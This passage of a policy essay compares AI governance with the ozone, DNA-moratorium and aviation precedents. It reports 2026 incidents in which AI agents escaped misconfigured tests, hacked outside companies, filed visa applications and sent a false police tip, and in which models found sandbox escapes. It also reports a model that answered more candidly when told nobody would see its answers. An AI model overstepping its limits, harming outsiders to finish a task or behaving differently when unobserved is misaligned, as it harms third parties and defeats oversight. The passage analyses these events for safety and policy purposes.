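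Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but raised three objections.

Perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks such as writing code and developers reward good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, the quantity from which perplexity is calculated, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

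Kaplan also objects that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any test that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's other concern that developers would use the time under the limit to find better training methods. Their models might then improve suddenly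 when the limit was relaxed.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He compared 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and found that among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the full rate. On these figures, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into everything the limit did not cover. Still, halving the speed would double the time available for safety research, which is the purpose of the limit.

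Other problems look easier to solve. Different models split text into tokens of different lengths, which makes their scores hard to compare, but Ivanov corrected for this. Some critics objected that OpenAI had tested its models only on code, which newer models are trained on more heavily, but Ivanov got similar results with code and ordinary web pages.

Kaplan would keep perplexity as one measure among several. He would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but nobody can measure them by counting chips. Even to check perplexity, inspectors would need access to the model from before reinforcement learning and a secret set of text that the developer could not have trained it on. Companies may resist giving inspectors that access. The United States once rejected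 a way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it worried about exposing companies' proprietary information.

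## How clear the evidence of danger from AI is, and how incidents are reported

By 1988 governments could track the danger from CFCs with one number, the amount of ozone overhead, which any country with the right instrument could measure for itself. Nobody has found a similar measure of the danger from AI. The evidence consists of theoretical arguments, real incidents and misbehaviour in tests, and much of what the public knows about the incidents and tests comes from the companies that sell the models.

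### What theory and tests can show

Like Molina and Rowland's argument, the theoretical argument for danger from AI was made before anyone had observed the harm. If a capable enough system ended up with the wrong goal, it would have a reason to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. But Molina and Rowland could start from laboratory measurements and production figures, and the AI argument has no such inputs. It provides no estimate of the odds of a disaster or the level of ability at which one becomes possible, and researchers disagree about whether training produces systems with stable goals at all.

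In September 2026 Anthropic published the results of a simulation based on an incident in which its Claude Mythos 5 model had attacked real computers. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulated runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

The newer models may be safer, but they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result may be weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are more aware of being in a test. Ozone scientists did not face this problem, because measuring ozone does not change it.

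*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) describes agents that can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take a person weeks. Measuring human performance on such a task means paying skilled people for weeks of work.

### The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed

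In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

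All four cases happened in tests of hacking ability built by the same outside company. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests, so it did have access.

| Model | What happened | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not |
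| An unreleased research model | It broke into outside accounts | It first concluded that it was in a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

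In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said.

Its researchers reran the incidents from various points and changed the evidence given to the model. Stronger hints that the internet was real did little to change Mythos 5's behaviour, and only unmistakable evidence stopped it. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they were shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task. The research model's decision to stop seems partly due to luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

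Anthropic concluded that the models were biased in their reasoning, reading evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and reckless, in that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It found no sign that they had hidden what they did, worked with other agents or pursued goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic had a reason to play the incidents down because it was investigating its own product. However, its September findings were more damaging than its July ones, and it published the full Mythos 5 transcript. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and records.

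More reports of incidents followed in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

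### An early signal or an engineering fault

The case for treating these incidents as an early signal is that the models did roughly what the theory predicts, pursuing a goal despite signs that they should stop. This happened with several models and at more than one company, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed anything so severe. Models of ozone depletion had similarly failed to predict the Antarctic ozone hole.

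Security specialists often see these incidents as more ordinary security problems. Writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar says the Hugging Face intrusion is about containment and argues that familiar security practice still decides the outcome. Anthropic agrees that its four cases would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. People had also told the models to hack something, with the usual safeguards switched off. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

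The engineering fault explains how the models got out but not what they did next. A well-behaved system would have stopped when it found that it was on the real internet, as the research model eventually did. The visa applications also weaken the ordinary explanation, because nobody had asked the model involved to attack anything.

The intrusions are better compared to the measurements of the late 1970s that found the expected chlorine compounds in the stratosphere than to the ozone hole. The hole was a large loss of the thing people wanted to protect, while the intrusions did limited damage. The measurements confirmed part of the mechanism but did not settle how much ozone the world would lose. Similarly, the intrusions confirm that a capable model may do harm to finish a task, but not that models will develop aims of their own and hide them, which is the part of the theory that leads to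 catastrophe.

### Why no single number settles the question

Anthropic's figures give very different impressions depending on what one divides by.

| What is counted | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the widest search | 7 of 481 million | One in 69 million |
| Hacking tests that might have reached the internet | 6 of 141,006 | One in 23,500 |
| Simulated replication, two newer models | | About 30% |
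| Simulated replication, Mythos 5 | | About 80% |

The first two rates include many runs in which the model probably had no internet access or nothing to gain from leaving its task, while the last two come from a situation designed to tempt the model to leave it. None of the rates measures how often models will meet such situations in ordinary use, or how much harm they could do there.

Anthropic therefore has to support its estimate of the risk with argument rather than direct measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case for low risk from misaligned models on eight linked claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that their known faults would do little harm. If the conclusion needed all eight claims, and each had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 66%. The actual argument is stronger because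 some claims would still support the conclusion if others failed, but readers have to judge how well they would do so.

METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

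A low risk from AI systems is not very reassuring if it depends on their limited abilities, because those abilities are rising fast. It is like concluding in 1980 that the ozone layer was safe mainly because factories had not yet made enough CFCs to harm it.

Companies also set thresholds in advance that are meant to trigger precautions when a model crosses them, but people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was low for the July models, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders have little chance of settling such disagreements. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic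 in October 2026* (2026), explaining that this evidence could help competitors. Even the people who saw it could interpret much of it in several ways.

### The International AI Safety Report and the ozone panels

The nearest equivalent to the ozone assessments is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. It is meant to summarise what scientists know about the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them, without recommending policies. The ozone science panel has a similar job, but the ozone treaty also has a technology panel, and AI has no equivalent body to tell governments what limits developers could meet.

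The AI report appears much more often than the ozone assessments, which come out every four years. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. Even so, the 2026 report was published five months before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their first intrusions.

The larger difference comes after publication. When an alarming finding about ozone is published, governments already have limits they can tighten and a set date for deciding whether to do so. The AI report comes out before summits that produce only non-binding declarations, so governments worried by it would first have to agree on a limit.

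### How AI incident reporting compares with aviation's

| | Near misses in aviation | AI incidents in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the reports | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | The developers, state governments and several federal agencies |
| Immunity | No fine or suspension for most honest mistakes reported within ten days | No general immunity, only advice to federal agencies |
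| Anonymity | NASA removes anything that identifies the people involved | Difficult, because there are so few frontier developers |
| Publication | Anyone can read the anonymous reports and safety bulletins | Mostly up to the developers |
| Duty to report | None | State laws cover the most serious incidents |

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and dams. They found that a reporting system can help an industry learn or hold companies to account, but rarely does both, because people who expect a fine will not report voluntarily. Countries that want both may need separate systems. In July 2025, by their count, only China and the European Union had adopted compulsory reporting for general-purpose AI. Several other schemes have appeared since,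 at very different stages:

- Laws already passed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states whose new AI laws deal with incident reporting. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).
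- Voluntary federal guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, recommends telling the government and sharing information with the public.
- A White House demand. In October a new task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic had reported ones involving government systems, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Officials were still designing the process in November.
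- A bill in Congress. Its sponsors introduced it in June, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported. It would give developers seven days to report, with fines of up to $2 million, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026).
- An industry proposal. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed an exchange called SAFE, in which participating organisations would share reports and governments could only observe.

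The compulsory schemes mostly cover accidents rather than near misses. New York's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet their state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Under rules like these, United's near miss at Dulles in 1974 would probably have gone unreported. GovAI wants the laws to cover near misses. The federal guidance already defines them, but it is voluntary.

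The US government has sent mixed signals on immunity. In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it would not act as a liability shield for AI companies (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). When the task force made its demand in October, it warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the government advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report. That advice would not stop a private lawsuit, and Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff as much as a safety engineer.

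Immunity is also harder to justify for AI than for aviation, because it would protect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars rather than a pilot who made an honest mistake. A reader of CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept this after so many failures of containment. A system more like aviation's would protect individual engineers. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

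Removing names from reports would do little to conceal which developer was involved. Only a few companies could have filed an anonymous report about a frontier model that applied for visas, whereas thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. The CircleID article, by a pilot who once filed a report with NASA, proposes keeping the reports confidential and publishing the lessons. New York keeps its reports confidential by exempting them from the state's public records law.

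The most important difference between aviation and AI may be that outsiders can observe aircraft. Radar shows when two aircraft come too close, even if neither crew reports it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the American aviation regulator's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Nobody could make such an estimate for AI, because companies miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January intrusion and about two months to notice the false police tip. It began looking for intrusions only after OpenAI had disclosed one, which Hugging Face had detected on its own.

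Reporting by developers also leaves out open-weight models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that University of Toronto researchers showed in June that these models could power malware that adapts as it spreads. No developer would be monitoring such malware if someone released it, so the paper calls for independent reporting as well.

### If the first serious failure cannot be survived

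Even an excellent reporting system would be useless if nobody survived the first serious failure. Rohin Shah, among others, has replied that smaller failures will come first. The events of 2026 support this view. Models broke out of tests and bothered a police department long before anyone thought the models could take over, and companies and governments noticed.

Suppose one failure in a hundred is unsurvivable. The chance that the first ten are all survivable is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so people would probably get at least ten warnings. But the chance that the first 70 are all survivable is slightly less than half. The reply therefore works only if people fix the cause after the first few failures. It also assumes that the share of unsurvivable failures stays the same. If the risk is low mainly because models are not yet very capable, as METR thinks, that share will rise as they improve.

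The reply is weakest for dangers that give no small warnings. Chlorine over Antarctica, for example, more than tripled before it visibly affected ozone. People can learn from a reckless AI model because it fails openly, but if a model behaved well until it could get away with something worse, there would be no earlier incidents to report. Anthropic's risk report lists sudden changes in abilities or behaviour among the limits of its argument.

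There is little evidence of such a model so far, and Anthropic found no concealment in the intrusions. But when its researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model more readily admitted that it might have caused harm if they told it that no outsider would see its answers.

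## Whether AI developers and governments have held back so far

If researchers restrain themselves once they take a danger seriously, AI developers should have begun to do so by now. Several of their leaders have said for years that AI could lead to catastrophe, and by the summer of 2026 their models had broken into other companies' computers. The biologists of 1974 had much less evidence of danger when they stopped their work. Two AI developers have also stopped or delayed some of their work, but they did so separately, for shorter periods than the biologists did, and with rivals close behind.

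### The 2017 principles and the 2023 letter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar, following the example of the biologists who had agreed on containment there in 1975. The researchers drew up 23 principles, including that teams should cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety, and that developers should keep strict control of AI systems designed to improve themselves. But the principles did not name any work that should stop, so people could endorse them without giving anything up.

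In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling on every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. No major developer adopted the pause, and progress seemed to speed up. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July.

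The 1974 letter asked others to join a halt that its signers were observing themselves. Most signers of the 2023 letter had no frontier model to stop training. They also wanted the pause to include all the main developers, which let each one wait for the rest. Harvard International Review adds that most recombinant DNA researchers worked at universities, while most AI developers work for private companies.

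### What OpenAI stopped and why it started again

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a small halt, the company's first that year. OpenAI had given some staff a model that could work on a problem for a long time, but withdrew it after it failed in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. The company built new tests and better monitoring, then let staff use the model again within limits.

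The next day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

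OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the intrusion, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous models, requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, even if nobody plans to release it.

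On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while researchers trained smaller models to see how they behaved. OpenAI had also begun to isolate its research computers more strictly and had expanded its monitoring. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important barrier and staff cannot rule out the danger within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the cost of running the models it covered.

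OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet despite these safeguards, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The biologists' weakened bacteria had also turned out to be hardier than expected.

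OpenAI ended its pauses much as the biologists had ended theirs, by resuming work under containment. That is sensible if the danger is that something will escape, but it offers less protection against a model that behaves well in the laboratory and causes harm after its developer releases it.

### What employees and company heads have asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

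The signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) describes this in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as a request for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the letter but notes that it does not call for a change of pace now. Berg's group had also asked the government to set up a committee, but the group's members stopped the riskiest experiments while they waited.

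Company heads went further in the autumn. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. It proposes a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit independent evaluators. The law would also limit the pace of development, including by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

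How much such a wait would slow a company depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Let *W* be the length of the wait. If research goes at speed *s* with the old model and *t* with the new one, then

time lost = *W* × (1 − *s*/*t*)

If the old model let a company work three times as fast as people could alone, and the new one four times as fast, a 90-day wait would set the company back about 22 days. If the new model let it work six times as fast, the same wait would set it back 45 days. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI was speeding up its own development most, and that speed-up is what Amodei wants the rule to prevent.

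On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Perplexity, the measure they suggested, has serious flaws, but the proposal resembles the 1975 rules that let biologists do riskier experiments only with stronger containment.

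### What Anthropic dropped and what it took on

In its original safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic said it would unilaterally pause training if it could not make its next models safe enough. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

The argument is reasonable if the other developers would continue anyway. But every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody stops. The biologists could have reasoned the same way in 1974.

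On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and the organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some were safety researchers and others wanted AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead.

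Twelve days later Anthropic announced several new restraints. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists them:

- It put off pretraining its next models from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could improve their alignment and protect them better from theft.
- It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters for detecting misuse.
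- It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several of the people who led its work on making models more capable.

Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is closer to precaution than a pause after a break-in would be. The 14-day wait is much weaker than the one Amodei wants for everyone. At the same speeds as before, it would set Anthropic back 3.5 to 7 days.

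Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, *AI: Reset to Zero*. This suggests that investors did not expect a short delay to do much damage, though one morning's trading is weak evidence about the long-term effects.

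### What the US government did

The government imposed the most forceful restraint of the year. In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. According to its text, the order did not create a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access only on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

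Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. The action shows that the government can restrict a frontier model within days without a new law. It controlled who could use two finished models but did not limit what a company may build.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how the voluntary framework works. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the government had not published the details of its review process, and in November The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about it. The biologists' rules, by contrast, were public, so critics could dispute them and other laboratories knew what they required.

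After the summer's intrusions, the White House mainly asked companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only a start, while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

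*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) described efforts by some members of Congress in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, and Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would serve the companies they were supposed to control.

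### How this compares with the DNA moratorium

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | OpenAI's August and September pauses | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called the halt | Leading researchers, for every laboratory | The company, for itself | The company, for itself |
| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment | Reinforcement learning on its latest models; later, training and testing of its most capable ones | Pretraining of the next generation of models |
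| Who could enforce it | Nobody during the halt | OpenAI's leaders | Anthropic's leaders |
| What would end it | An international meeting on safe ways to proceed | Better containment and monitoring | Enough progress on security and alignment |
| What rivals could gain | A head start, if they ignored the halt | Two weeks, then 11 days | At least six weeks |

All the halts were fairly narrow, which made them easier to accept. The most important difference, shown in the first row, is that the biologists all stopped together, while OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone. The biologists lost time without falling behind one another, but the two companies gave up both time and their competitive position. In that respect, a company that pauses alone sacrifices more than a biologist did and has more reason to keep the pause short.

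When one company pauses, outsiders also learn little about what its rivals are doing. Biologists who broke the moratorium could not have published their results, but an AI developer can make money without publishing how or when it trained its model.

The companies also decide for themselves when it is safe to resume. At Asilomar, about 140 scientists from competing laboratories made that decision together. They were judging their own field, but each could object to someone else's experiments, as Robert Pollack had objected to Berg's. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on safeguards, but the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

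Independent evaluators with the same access as employees could warn AI developers about hazards, as Pollack warned Berg. Anthropic has begun working with some, and the White House accord encourages other developers to do the same. But these evaluators cannot stop a training run, just as Pollack could not force Berg to heed his warning. Their influence depends on whether the company listens or fears what they might tell the public.

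### Whether restraint has really begun

The case that AI developers have begun to hold back rests on what companies have done rather than what they have signed. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work within weeks of a break-in that had done limited damage, and said that its new precautions had brought great cost and delays to its research. By contrast, DuPont took almost fourteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning to promise to stop making CFCs. OpenAI also acted on a threshold it had written down before Astra existed, although it had only preliminary evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Anthropic then delayed its next models without waiting for another incident. Amodei has also asked for laws that would bind his own company, whereas CFC makers resisted regulation for more than a decade.

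Sceptics can answer that these restraints were brief, partial and conditional. OpenAI's two main pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, while the biologists' lasted seven months. During the second, OpenAI held a launch event for products that would make AI more independent in everyday life. Many of the larger proposals would bind a developer only if its competitors accepted them too, and a developer that asks for a law gives up nothing until the law passes. The February decision shows that a company can drop a promise when keeping it might mean falling behind. Constantin points out that the day before Amodei called for a speed limit on AI improving AI, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

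Both descriptions are accurate, and most of the evidence shows only limited restraint. Developers have shown that they will stop to repair a fault they have found, much as regulators ground an aircraft after an accident. There is much less evidence that they would decide not to build a model because it might be too dangerous. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run and Anthropic's six-week delay come closest, but both companies expect to go ahead once they are satisfied with their safeguards.

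Developers' offers to slow down if others do the same still have some value. If the offers are sincere, an agreement that lets developers check each other's compliance might be enough to make them slow down. Even insincere offers make it harder for developers to oppose such an agreement later. In the 1970s, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if the science justified it, which let critics hold the company to its word, although it took many years to act.

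### Whether agreement will take a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British think tank Chatham House, doubts that foresight will lead to binding international limits. It argues that the United States sees no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, while China cannot accept outsiders inspecting its companies' confidential models. Better summits would not change either position, but a crisis might, because governments would have to decide quickly and opponents would find it harder to block an agreement.

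Their examples include the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new international rules for banks, and the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world. Governments strengthened their cybersecurity agencies after the attack. They do not want a crisis or think that one reliably produces good rules, and they cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. They think a crisis is most useful when institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place, so they want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable and prepare ways to shut models down.

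The summer's intrusions were a small test of this argument. They caused enough alarm to produce pauses, an accord and an American demand for incident reports, but not a binding limit. Wilkinson and colleagues would expect this outcome from incidents that hurt few people, but governments may instead have set no limit because they do not think the danger justifies one.

*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, is more hopeful. In July, 170 countries met in Geneva and found some common ground on how to begin governing AI. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the United Nations to take "no regret" steps now, such as giving scientists a formal role in the talks and combining existing safety standards into a common baseline. They also want independent tests before developers release new systems. Countries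 can do much of this without a crisis, but none of the immediate steps would require developers to slow down.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the American ban on CFC sprays both came about without a crisis, but neither was a binding agreement between rival governments. The Montreal Protocol was, and governments signed it only after the ozone hole was discovered. Before the discovery, they had spent years building a shared scientific assessment and had agreed in Vienna to cooperate, so they already had a forum and a subject for negotiation.

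Waiting for a crisis is also a much worse plan for AI than it was for banking. Governments were able to write new rules after the 2007–08 financial crisis, but they might not be able to do so after the first serious failure of advanced AI.
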